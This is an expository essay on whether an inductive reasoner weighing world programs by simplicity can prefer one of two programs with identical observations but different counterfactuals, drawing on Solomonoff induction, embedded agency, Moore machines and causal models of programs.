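# World programs with the same observations and different counterfactuals: can an inductive reasoner choose between them?

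## World programs, hidden states and the question of what would have happened otherwise

A world program is a computer program that serves as a complete hypothesis about the world. As it runs, it passes through a series of internal states, which represent what happens in the world, and outputs a stream of observations, which represent what a reasoner perceives there. The reasoner receives only the observations, so it has to form any beliefs about the internal states by working out which programs could have produced its observation history, the sequence of everything it has perceived so far.

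Two world programs can produce the same observations forever, and even pass through the same internal states, but differ in what would have happened if one of those states had been different. Philosophers call questions about what would have happened counterfactual. Can a reasoner that weighs programs by their simplicity have any grounds for preferring one of the two, or does its preference come only from the weights it started with?

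### Weighing programs by length

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method, now called Solomonoff induction, for predicting how a sequence will continue. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) describes it as a series of turns. On each turn the environment emits one bit, and the reasoner gives a probability that the next bit will be a 1. The candidate environments are all the programs of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Before any data arrive, a program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ. After each observation the reasoner drops every program that printed the wrong bit or stopped before printing one. Its probability that the next bit will be a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

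Suppose there are only three programs, of 10, 12 and 13 bits, and the reasoner has seen 0110. The 10-bit program starts with most of the weight, but it prints 0100, so the reasoner rules it out at the third bit. The 12-bit program prints 01101 and the 13-bit program prints 01100, so both survive. Their weights are 2⁻¹² and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of two to one, so the reasoner gives a 1 on the next turn a probability of two thirds. If a program makes random choices, it gives each observation a probability, and the reasoner multiplies the program's weight by that probability. The full method does all this with infinitely many programs. No computer can carry it out, but it can serve as a standard for judging methods that a computer can carry out.

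Soares justifies weighting explanations by length with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ possible explanations that are N bits long, so any particular long one must get less weight. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, instead assumes that some program computes the world and that nobody knows which. If the universal machine's input is a string of coin tosses, the chance that the tosses spell out a given n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. On either account, the choice of universal machine matters because it determines how long each program is.

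Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to the true probabilities. This strong guarantee covers only predictions of the next bit, not inferences about the hidden states that generate the bits.

### From the states of a world to the percepts of a reasoner

Solomonoff's programs must print the observations, but they can compute them in any way. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides this task between two programs. The first, q, generates the whole history of a universe as a string of bits, u, which Hutter pictures as the data file of a high-resolution film running from the big bang to the end. The second, s, reads u and extracts the bits that one observer records, such as a camera at a certain spot on Earth. Among the pairs (q, s) whose extracted bits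 agree with every bit observed so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). Together q and s form one world program, with u as its internal states and the extracted bits as its observations.

Without the second term, a worthless theory would score best. A very short program writes the counting numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, in one endless string. Every finite string appears somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe. But to find this record, the observer program s would have to contain it, so s would be as long as the record itself. In a universe with ordinary laws, s needs far fewer bits to locate an observer. Hutter estimates about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among seven billion. The same trade-off between q and s applies to the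 old dispute over the solar system. Putting the Sun at the centre makes q simpler, but s must then convert the positions of the planets into positions as seen from Earth. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits in q than the conversion added to s.

Hutter's camera only films the world, but a reasoner is also part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy, an embedded reasoner, lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her thoughts and choices are events in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness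 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, group AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter built on Solomonoff induction, with Alexei, because AIXI treats its own way of choosing as something that no event in the environment can overwrite.

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that contains it. Soares uses a small example to show that shrinking Solomonoff's method to fit inside the world does not solve this problem. Suppose a reasoner considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. Considering them all takes the reasoner more than t steps per turn. Any world that computes the reasoner must also run for more than t steps per turn, so the reasoner gives weight zero to every world in which it exists. Of the several proposed repairs, Wyeth and Hutter think highly of one that lets AIXI consult an oracle, an imagined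 device that answers questions about machines of AIXI's own kind. This version still assumes unlimited computing power.

An embedded reasoner also needs a bridge hypothesis, which is a hypothesis about which parts of the modelled world correspond to its own percepts. Of the reasoner's needs, this one bears most on hidden states. It arises because the reasoner's theory of the world describes particles or fields, while its percepts are colours and sounds. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of such reasoners, made the point in an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics alone are not a hypothesis about percepts, because they don't specify what an eye will see when the head turns two degrees to the right.

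Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think it likely that a bridge takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. Hutter's small numbers are consistent with this, because they cover only the observer's address and not how the observer's senses work. Kosoy also objects that a reasoner which starts from its percepts finds the wrong things simple. If someone throws a towel over the reasoner's camera, all the pixels go black. "All pixels black" takes very few bits to describe, so a program in which a constant of nature changes when that happens is only slightly longer than one in which physics stays the same. A physicist would find a law that mentions one particular camera extremely contrived.

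Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, works through the trade between physics and bridge with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai perceives colours in groups of four:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, where each tile is white, black or grey and changes by fixed rules that depend on its neighbours. Cai also supposes that the four colours in a group show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

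Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the other turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black. Hypothesis B has only one physical rule, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but it adds an exception to the bridge, where a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

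Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours but disagree about the hidden state of the grid. When cyan appeared in the northern position in the third group, the tile there was black if A is true and gray if B is true. Comparing their total complexity in bits might favour one of them, though each is simple where the other is complicated. Bensinger warns against simplifying only the world or only the bridge between the world and experience. If the bridge can be arbitrarily complex, the universe could be a single apricot, with each atom linked to some experience in its own elaborate way. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, the world has to consist of objects shaped exactly like the reasoner's mental states.

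Cai can also wait. The two hypotheses imply different future grids and colours, so the data will eventually count against at least one of them.

### Two programs with one history

Waiting for more observations will not help a reasoner choose between the next two programs. Let g be a short fixed rule that gives one bit for each step t. The two programs use g as follows.

- COPY sets X := g(t), then Y := X, and prints Y.
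- TWO-SOURCE sets X := g(t), then Y := g(t), and prints Y.

For example, let g(t) be 1 when t is a multiple of 3 and 0 otherwise. The last row repeats step 3, except that someone outside the program changes X from 1 to 0 after the program sets it.

| Step t | g(t) | COPY: X, Y, printed bit | TWO-SOURCE: X, Y, printed bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
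| 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, with X flipped | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Without the flip, COPY and TWO-SOURCE print the same bits at every step, and X and Y take the same values in both. When X is flipped, COPY prints a different bit because it computes Y from X. TWO-SOURCE gets Y from g, so its printed bit doesn't change. At step 4 both runs are back to normal, because X gets a fresh value from g. Similarly, one wall clock may drive another through a cable, or both may follow the same radio signal. The clocks show the same time in either case, but stopping the first clock stops the second only if the cable drives it.

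The flip is an intervention, meaning that it sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged. A program's counterfactual structure is everything it implies about what would have followed if its internal states had been different. COPY and TWO-SOURCE have different counterfactual structures but the same history, provided that X and Y count as the same states in both. The shared names make that look obvious. Unlike Cai's two hypotheses, these programs don't differ about the actual shade of a tile or about future colours.

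The problem arose because some proposals for finding the reasoner inside a world hypothesis depend on what the states of that world would have done in other circumstances. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, as Kosoy explained it to Filan, a universe runs a program when the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The actual history of a world may therefore not be enough to determine whether the reasoner is in it.

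COPY and TWO-SOURCE both fit a reasoner's observation history, and both will fit everything it observes while the program runs undisturbed. The question is whether the reasoner has grounds for believing that Y gets its value from X rather than directly from g.

Choosing between the two programs raises three questions. The first is whether any observation, including the result of an experiment that the reasoner carries out within its world, could shift the posterior odds, the ratio of the two programs' weights given the data. The second is whether a difference in program length can be a reason to believe something about the world. COPY reads a variable where TWO-SOURCE calls g a second time, but the resulting difference in length might only reflect the universal machine used to encode the programs. The third is whether some feature of the world makes it true that Y would have changed along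 with X. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A simplicity rule might rank the two programs firmly although nothing in the world corresponds to the ranking, and there might be a fact about what Y would have done that no evidence could reveal.

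## When two world programs count as observationally equivalent

COPY and TWO-SOURCE print the same output and have the same internal states. Other pairs of programs can match in only one of these ways. How far two programs agree determines what evidence, if any, could separate them.

### Four grades of agreement

Two programs agree so far if they have given the same observations up to now. Suppose one program prints 0 forever, while another prints 0 for 999 steps and then prints 1. After ten observations they agree so far, but a reasoner who waits until step 1,000 can rule one of them out.

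Two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same observations at every step of the actual run. If the programs make random choices, they must give every observation history the same probability. Waiting never separates such programs, but many programs take inputs as they run, and a reasoner may be able to influence those inputs. For example, the program ECHO receives one bit at each step, stores it as S and prints S. The program ZERO ignores the bit it receives, sets S to 0 and prints S. If every input happens to be 0, both programs print 0 at every step. A single input of 1 would separate them, because ECHO would print 1 and ZERO would print 0.

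Two programs are response-equivalent if they give the same observations for every input sequence. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this definition for finite-state machines. An experimenter who controls the inputs can't tell response-equivalent programs apart, but someone who looks inside them might. For example, STILL and TICK both print each input bit as it arrives, and each has a variable Z that affects nothing else. Z is always 0 in STILL but alternates between 0 and 1 in TICK.

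Two programs are history-equivalent if all their named internal states, including the printed bit, have the same values at every step of the actual run. The term comes from *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), where it describes causal models whose variables all take the same values in one observed case. No one can tell history-equivalent programs apart by observing the actual run, even if they can see every hidden state.

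History equivalence requires a variable correspondence, a rule that determines which parts of two programs count as the same state. For example, a variant of ECHO might store the opposite of each input bit and flip it back before printing. It has the same history as ECHO if its stored 1 counts as ECHO's stored 0, and a different history if its stored 1 counts as ECHO's stored 1. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes comparing models with different variables by the causal information that their common variables can express. Applying this proposal requires first deciding which variables are common.

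Observational equivalence guarantees agreement so far. Response equivalence and history equivalence each guarantee observational equivalence, provided that both programs receive the same inputs in the actual run. Neither of these two guarantees the other. When every input is 0, ECHO and ZERO have the same history, since S is always 0 in both, but they would respond differently to a 1. STILL and TICK respond identically to every input but have different histories, because no fixed renaming of Z's values can turn a constant sequence into an alternating one.

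| Pair of programs | Agree so far | Observationally equivalent | Response-equivalent | History-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for ever, and zeros until step 1,000 (seen at step 10) | yes | no | no | no |
| ECHO and ZERO, with every input 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| STILL and TICK | yes | yes | yes | no |
| COPY and TWO-SOURCE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### What a complete record leaves open

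COPY and TWO-SOURCE take no inputs, so they are response-equivalent simply because each has only one possible run. They would still be response-equivalent if g(t) were replaced in both programs by a bit supplied from outside at each step. COPY would then set X to the supplied bit and copy X into Y, while TWO-SOURCE would set both X and Y to the supplied bit. For every input sequence, X, Y and the printed bit would be the same in both programs. A reasoner with a complete record of X and Y for every possible input sequence therefore could not tell which program produced it, even though flipping X would still change what COPY prints and not what TWO-SOURCE prints.

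The record can't distinguish the rules Y := X and Y := g(t) because they give different results only when X differs from g(t), which never happens in an undisturbed run. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that such gaps set a minimum error for any learner that only observes. Suppose two causal models fit all the data but disagree about the results of a fraction d of the possible interventions. Any learner's answers must differ from those of at least one model on at least d/2 of the possible interventions. If that model is the true one, the learner is wrong at least that often. More data can't reduce this minimum if the models differ only in situations that never arise. On the single question of how flipping X would affect the bit that COPY or TWO-SOURCE prints, d is 1 and the minimum is one half, so no learner is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

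The same paper includes an experiment with images of coloured handwritten digits. Digits of 5 and above were close to red and smaller ones close to green, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour gave every image the same label. Neural networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit in an image, the networks' labels differed from the shape rule's in 26% of cases, because the networks had learned the colour rule. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the figure fell to 3%. Those training images included green nines and red twos, which show whether the label follows shape or colour. COPY and TWO-SOURCE never produce an observation that could distinguish them in this way.

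A record constrains the rules even less if each variable has its own hidden background bit that can reverse the result of its rule. Suppose the record shows X = 1 and Y = 1. The rule "Y copies X" fits if Y's background bit left the result unchanged, and "Y is the opposite of X" fits if the bit reversed it. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that for any set of rules of this form, exactly one setting of the background bits reproduces the record. Over a long run, a world program must supply all those bits, which may make it longer or its observations less probable. COPY and TWO-SOURCE match each other without background bits.

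*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) defines three grades of equivalence for structural causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from other variables and background inputs. Models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to the values of their variables. They are interventionally equivalent if this remains true after any intervention, and counterfactually equivalent if they also agree on how the actual outcome relates to what would have happened otherwise. Each grade implies the one before it, but not the reverse. In an example from *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020), two models give the same probabilities to everything observed, but setting one variable to 3 leaves another variable with an average of 0 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

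Even interventions may not reveal what would have happened in a particular case. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* gives an example with two hidden coins, E₁ and E₂, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Two models, here named PRODUCT and SEPARATE, both set X₁ := E₁. PRODUCT sets X₂ := X₁ × E₂, while SEPARATE sets X₂ := E₂. Whatever value an experimenter sets X₁ to, X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both models, so no number of such experiments can distinguish the models.

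Suppose the experimenter set X₁ to −1 and X₂ came out as 1. If PRODUCT is true, E₂ must have been −1, so X₂ would have been −1 had the experimenter set X₁ to 1, whereas if SEPARATE is true, X₂ would still have been 1. As *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains, a structural causal model also specifies how outcomes with and without an intervention are related when the background inputs stay the same. COPY and TWO-SOURCE are easier to tell apart than PRODUCT and SEPARATE, because a single flip of X would distinguish COPY from TWO-SOURCE.

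### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

In 1956 Edward Moore published "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines", a study of what an experimenter can learn about a machine just by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. The machine, now called a Moore machine, has a finite number of states, each with a fixed output. Its current state and the next input determine its next state.

Moore first showed that an experimenter with only one copy of a machine may be unable to find out which state it started in, even if some experiment could tell any two of its states apart. Take a machine with four states, where P, Q and R show 0 and S shows 1:

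| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | S | R |
| Q | 0 | P | R |
| R | 0 | S | S |
| S | 1 | Q | Q |

If the experimenter sees a 0 and then enters 0, P and R both lead to S, and no later observation can reveal which was the starting state. If the experimenter enters 1 instead, P and Q both lead to R. Each input destroys information that the other would have preserved. With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter could identify that state by entering 0 in one and 1 in the other, but a reasoner has only one copy of its world.

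Moore's second theorem states that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. If the longest experiment used n inputs, one such machine is the original with an added counter that changes the output only after n inputs. A longer experiment would distinguish this machine from the original, but a machine with a long enough counter would match the original on that experiment too. Finite observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a system but never a maximum (Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*).

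Fields applies the theorem to an observer who is part of the environment being observed. No number of recorded results can tell this observer whether they cover every state of the environment or only some. The theorem therefore rules out using Occam's razor, as people often do, to infer that the recorded states are the only ones. Fields adds that scientists may still adopt the smaller model as a hypothesis and design experiments with it. A Solomonoff reasoner does much the same, since it never has to treat any program as proved. Moore's second theorem is also less of an obstacle than COPY and TWO-SOURCE, because a long enough experiment can always rule out any one of the rivals it supplies.

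With the right data, a learner can arrive at the correct machine. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) describes what the recorded runs should contain for its algorithm to do so. They should cover all the states and transitions of the smallest correct machine and include inputs that distinguish its states. But the learner doesn't know the machine's states in advance, so it can't check from the record alone that the runs meet these conditions.

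### Merging states that no input can tell apart

Suppose a sealed lamp has one button, and each press turns the light on or off. At every step the experimenter either presses the button or leaves it alone. Here is one machine that behaves this way:

| State | Light | Next state if left alone | Next state if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: off, never used | off | A | B |
| B: on | on | B | C |
| C: off after use | off | C | B |

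A machine with only two states, OFF and ON, behaves the same way. If the experimenter presses, waits, then presses twice, the three-state machine goes through A, B, B, C, B and the two-state machine goes through OFF, ON, ON, OFF, ON. In both cases the light is off, on, on, off, on.

A simple procedure proves that the two machines match for every sequence of presses. It first groups the states of the larger machine by their output, which puts A and C together and leaves B alone. It then checks whether any input sends two members of one group to different groups. Without a press, A and C each stay where they are, in the same group. A press sends both to B. Since no input separates A from C, they can merge into OFF, while B becomes ON. In a larger machine, some groups would fail the check, and the procedure would split them and check again until no group needed splitting.

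The same states can also be found by comparing input histories. John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem in 1957 for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Two histories belong in the same group if the outputs that follow them would be the same however the inputs continued. For the lamp, a history with no presses belongs with a history with two presses, but not with a history with one. Each group becomes one state of the minimal machine, which is the smallest machine that gives the required responses. All response-equivalent machines have the same minimal machine, apart from the names of its states. *Moore machines duality* (Peyrière, 2021) gives a short algorithm for finding the minimal machine and an elementary proof that it is unique.

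*Computational Mechanics* uses a similar construction for random processes, grouping together all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future. It calls these groups causal states and proves that they give the smallest model consistent with accurate prediction. Despite the name, the grouping depends only on these predictions, not on what would happen if someone changed a variable.

### Minimality as an added rule

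The minimal machine is unique, but that doesn't make it the true structure behind the observations. The lamp might have a paper seal inside that tears the first time someone presses the button. State A would then differ physically from state C, and the three-state machine would describe the lamp more fully, although the light would never show the difference. If there is no seal, the two-state machine leaves nothing out. The presses and the light are the same in either case, so a preference for the two-state machine has to come from a rule the experimenter brings to the data. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) comes close to treating the minimal machine as the true structure when it states that "a complex system's architecture lies in its causal states".

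The verdict also depends on what the rule counts. Moore's result is about the number of states in machines where each state and input lead to exactly one next state. If several next states are possible, there can be several smallest machines that differ in more than the names of their states. The causal-state model is minimal in another sense, since its states store less information than those of any other model that predicts equally well, according to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025). Solomonoff's method counts the bits in a program, which can give a very different ranking. For example, a machine that prints a 1 at every millionth step and 0 otherwise needs a million states, but a program for it can be very short.

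Choosing the minimal machine doesn't decide between COPY and TWO-SOURCE. When g(t) is 1 at every multiple of 3, both programs reduce to the same ring of three states, which print 0, 0 and 1. The ring has no separate parts for X and Y, so it can't show whether Y gets its value from X. It also has different counterfactuals from the two programs. Moving the ring back one state at step 3 would make every later 1 come a step late, but flipping X has no such lasting effect in COPY or TWO-SOURCE.

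## How a program comes to have counterfactuals

A function pairs each input with an output. The function that maps a list of numbers to the largest one has no steps or intermediate results, so nothing inside it could have been different. Programs that compute this function do have steps and intermediate results. *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020) gives two examples. One program reads through the list and keeps the largest number so far in a variable. The other shuffles a copy of the list until the numbers happen to be in increasing order, then returns the last one.

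Given the list 3, 8, 5, both programs return 8. The first program keeps the largest number so far in a variable. If that variable had held 9 after the second number, the program would have returned 9. The second program has no such variable, so we can't ask the same question about it. Even for the first program, the answer depends on changing only that variable and leaving the rest of the program the same. A program has counterfactuals only once someone has specified what its variables are and what it means to change one.

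### Holding a variable fixed during a run

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention as a change to the program's code. The experimenter chooses some variables and a value for each. New instructions at the start set the variables to those values, and a check before every later instruction prevents them from being overwritten. The rest of the program runs as before, and any instruction that reads one of these variables gets the chosen value.

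Holding X at 0 during step 3 has the same results as flipping it. COPY prints 0, and TWO-SOURCE still prints 1.

Icard's definition can give surprising results when a variable changes during a run. In one of his examples, Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already going. Each checks once, at the start. The program has five variables that begin at 0: A (Alf is in trouble), B (Bea goes), C (Cam goes), D (Bea intends to go) and E (Cam intends to go).

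| Instruction | Holding A at 1 | Holding A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If A = 1 and C = 0, then D := 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| If A = 1 and B = 0, then E := 1 | E becomes 1 | E stays 0 |
| B := D | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| C := E | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

In the program, if Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home. A structural causal model with the same variables can't make both statements true, because fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway never changes the rest of the model. In the program, B is 0 when Cam checks and becomes 1 only later, so holding it at 1 from the start changes what Cam does. A structural causal model could make both statements true if it had separate variables for "Bea is going at the start" and "Bea is going at the end".

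*On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) uses the same kind of intervention to define when such a statement is true. "If α were true, β would be true" holds for a program if β is true at the end of every halting run in which α is held fixed. A deterministic program has at most one such run, and if it has none, the statement is vacuously true.

When a program makes random choices, we also need information about those choices to say what would have happened in a particular run. Icard illustrates this with a race. A tortoise starts at position 1 and moves forward one place per step. A hare starts at 0 and, at each step, has a one-in-four chance of jumping one to seven places. In one run, the hare jumps one place, rests, then jumps three places and catches the tortoise at position 4. Would it have caught up by then if it had still been at 0 after the first step?

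Finding the answer takes three stages, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the random choices from what happened. Action sets the hare's position after the first step to 0. Prediction runs the changed program with the same later choices, which put the hare at 0 and then at 3, one place behind the tortoise. There is no recorded choice to reuse for the fourth step. The hare would need to jump at least two places, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7, or 3/14.

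### Programs that respond to being changed

Ibeling and Icard's 2018 paper also proves that programs can have almost any counterfactuals. Given any finite list of conditional statements that respects a few weak rules of logic, some program makes them all true. The proof relies on a program's ability to test whether someone is holding a variable fixed. The program saves the value of X, tries to flip it, and checks whether it changed. If it changed, the program restores it. If not, someone must be holding X fixed, and the program runs a branch written for that intervention, which can produce any result the programmer chooses.

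For example, a variant of COPY could run this test at each step, setting Y to 1 if someone is holding X and copying X into Y otherwise. If nobody intervenes, the variant prints the same bits as COPY and TWO-SOURCE, and X and Y have the same values at the end of every step. But if someone holds X at 0, the variant prints 1 even when g(t) is 0 and X would have been 0 anyway. Unless something rules such programs out, the same observations are compatible with many more counterfactual structures than those of COPY and TWO-SOURCE, and the reasoner has to choose among them all.

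Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, do rule them out. They allow a program to write each variable only once, so X at step 3 and X at step 4 are different variables. Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway must change nothing, and a variable may influence only later ones. Every intervention that a computer could carry out must also leave all the variables with definite values. For every program that meets these conditions, there is a structural causal model whose rules a computer can follow and which gives the same values under every such intervention, and vice versa. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) extends the result to programs with random bits, once those bits are fixed.

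The 2019 paper calls two programs equivalent if they give the same values under every computable intervention, and weakly equivalent if they give the same values when nobody intervenes. COPY and TWO-SOURCE are weakly equivalent but not equivalent.

Even someone who has the full text of a program may be unable to work out its counterfactual structure. Icard says that X directly causes Y if changing X can change Y while every other variable is held fixed. A computer can search for two interventions that differ only in X and give different values of Y. If X directly causes Y, the search will eventually find such a pair, but otherwise it may run forever. Icard proves that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether one variable directly causes another.

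### Drawing a recursive program as a causal diagram

A program that calls itself can also be expanded into a diagram of variables and rules. For example, the usual program f for the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) returns 1 if n is 0 and n × f(n − 1) otherwise. So f(5) depends on f(4), which depends on f(3), and so on down to f(0).

In the diagram, each call is a small circuit that receives n, tests whether n is 0, passes n − 1 to the next circuit and multiplies the answer that comes back by n. Every circuit has the same wiring, and this symmetry lets a few lines of text define an infinite chain of them. The calculation still stops, because the circuit that receives 0 returns 1 without using the circuits after it.

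The diagram determines what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11. Normally f(3) is 6, f(4) is 24 and f(5) is 120. If someone replaces the 6 with 11, f(4) becomes 44 and f(5) becomes 220. We only have to imagine that one intermediate value in the calculation has changed, not that the laws of arithmetic are different.

Other programs for the same function don't give 220. One program could start with 1 and multiply by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, producing 5, 20, 60, 120 and 120. None of these values is the factorial of 3, so there is nothing to replace with 11. Another program could look up the answer in a table of factorials. Changing the entry for 3 to 11 would leave the entry for 5 at 120. The value 220 therefore comes from reading the recursive program in a particular way, not from the factorial function itself.

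### Choosing what can change

Koppel and Jackson wanted to define what programmers mean when they say that one piece of software depends on another. They treat an intervention as any permitted transformation of a program, and a variable as a piece of the program's state at some point in its run. Someone has to decide which transformations to permit, and that choice affects whether COPY and TWO-SOURCE differ, although both print 1 at step 3 in an undisturbed run.

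| Change made | COPY prints at step 3 | TWO-SOURCE prints at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip X before the program sets Y | 0 | 1 |
| Flip X after the program sets Y | 1 | 1 |
| Flip Y before the program prints it | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the line X := g(t) with X := 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change g so that g(3) = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first and fourth changes reveal a difference. Of these two, flipping a state affects a single step here, while replacing a line of code affects every step. In more complicated programs, it can be harder to specify when a change happens. Koppel and Jackson note that a description such as "the value of i in the fifth pass through the loop" may not identify the same moment once an intervention has altered the run. They regard finding a generally satisfactory way to do this as an unsolved problem.

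A program's counterfactuals also depend on whether we consider its source text or its machine code. The source texts of COPY and TWO-SOURCE have different counterfactual structures, but a compiler could translate both into identical machine code, because it usually has to preserve only what a program outputs. This code would avoid repeated work by computing g(t) once and keeping the result in a register inside the processor. It would then print the result from the register and write it from there to the memory cells for X and Y. Flipping the memory cell for X would not change the printed bit in either program, but flipping the register early enough would change it in both.

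Some changes produce states that make little sense. Suppose a program stores a piece of text and, separately, its length in characters. Koppel and Jackson point out that raising the stored length without lengthening the text can crash the program for reasons unrelated to the question being investigated. Similarly, if a world program stored both a ball's height and the energy due to that height, changing only one would break the connection between them. Koppel and Jackson therefore add a separate specification of which changes are valid, and argue that the text of a program generally doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

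A program's counterfactuals also depend on how many variables can change at once. In another of their examples, five controllers vote on whether a robot turns left or right, and their different algorithms always give the same answer. Changing one controller's vote never alters the robot's path, but changing three does.

*Equivalent Causal Models* gives an example in which adding one variable can create a causal connection. In terms of g, the larger of its two models sets V := g(t) and X := g(t), then sets Y to 1 if g(t) is 1 or if V and X are both 1. Changing X alone never affects Y, because Y is 1 whenever g(t) is 1, and when g(t) is 0, V is also 0, so Y stays 0 whatever X is. As long as nobody can change V, this model behaves like TWO-SOURCE. But if someone holds V at 1 while g(t) is 0, Y takes the value of X. So X can influence Y only if V is on the list of things that can be changed.

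### Matching the states of two programs

Two programs can disagree about what would happen if X changed only when a correspondence between their variables specifies which state in each program counts as X. For this correspondence, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses an abstraction map, which translates each state of one system into a state of another. The map also translates interventions, so changing a state in the first system counts as changing the matching state in the second. Two programs disagree if matching interventions lead to results that don't match.

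COPY and TWO-SOURCE have different counterfactuals if X in one program is matched with X in the other, and Y with Y. The difference disappears if X and Y are merged into a single variable Z with only two permitted values, "both 0" and "both 1". Both programs then have the rule Z := g(t), and any change to Z has the same effect on the printed bit in each.

Renaming can remove the disagreement without merging anything. To carry out Y := g(t), TWO-SOURCE has to compute a value and then store it in Y. We can call this value R, which gives the program the rules X := g(t), R := g(t) and Y := R. If X in COPY corresponds to R in TWO-SOURCE, flipping either one flips Y, and the two programs agree. The variable called X in TWO-SOURCE then affects nothing else and has no counterpart in COPY.

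The history gives no reason to match X in COPY with X in TWO-SOURCE rather than with R, since all three variables equal g(t) at every step. A richer pair of programs might provide one. For example, if X represented a clock by the door and R a signal in a wire, their positions and other connections could show that X in COPY corresponds to X in TWO-SOURCE. But those positions and connections are also states of the programs, so they would also have to be matched between the programs.

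Without limits on the correspondence, the claim that a program has a particular inner structure means almost nothing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem about neural networks, which compute by passing numbers through layers. If the translation between states can be as complicated as one likes, every network implements every algorithm for the task it performs, under the mild conditions that the network is large enough and its layers lose roughly no information. Such a translation performs much of the algorithm's computation itself, although it is only supposed to find the algorithm in the network.

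*Equivalent Causal Models* avoids this problem, in the cases it covers, by requiring every variable that two models share to correspond to itself. Other variables may be added or removed if the causal relations between the shared ones stay the same. For example, a model in which C determines E directly is equivalent, as far as C and E are concerned, to one in which C determines D and D determines E. By this standard, adding R to TWO-SOURCE makes no difference, and COPY and TWO-SOURCE are still not equivalent with respect to X and Y. But the rule assumes that we have already decided which variables the programs share, and renaming X as R calls that decision into question.

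### Changing the starting conditions instead of the rules

An intervention breaks a rule. For example, setting X to 0 when g(t) is 1 breaks the rule X := g(t). *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops an alternative in which every rule still holds and something earlier would have had to be different.

Their main example has three variables and three background inputs, with the rules X := U₁, Y := X + U₂ and Z := X + Y + U₃. Suppose X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, which means that U₁ and U₂ are 1 and U₃ is −1. The counterfactual question is what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X and the background inputs unchanged, so Z would have been 3. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the rules and changes the background inputs so that Y becomes 3. Changing only U₂ to 2 makes Z equal to 3, while changing only U₁ to 2 makes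 X equal to 2 and Z equal to 4. Splitting the change equally between U₁ and U₂ makes Z equal to 3.5.

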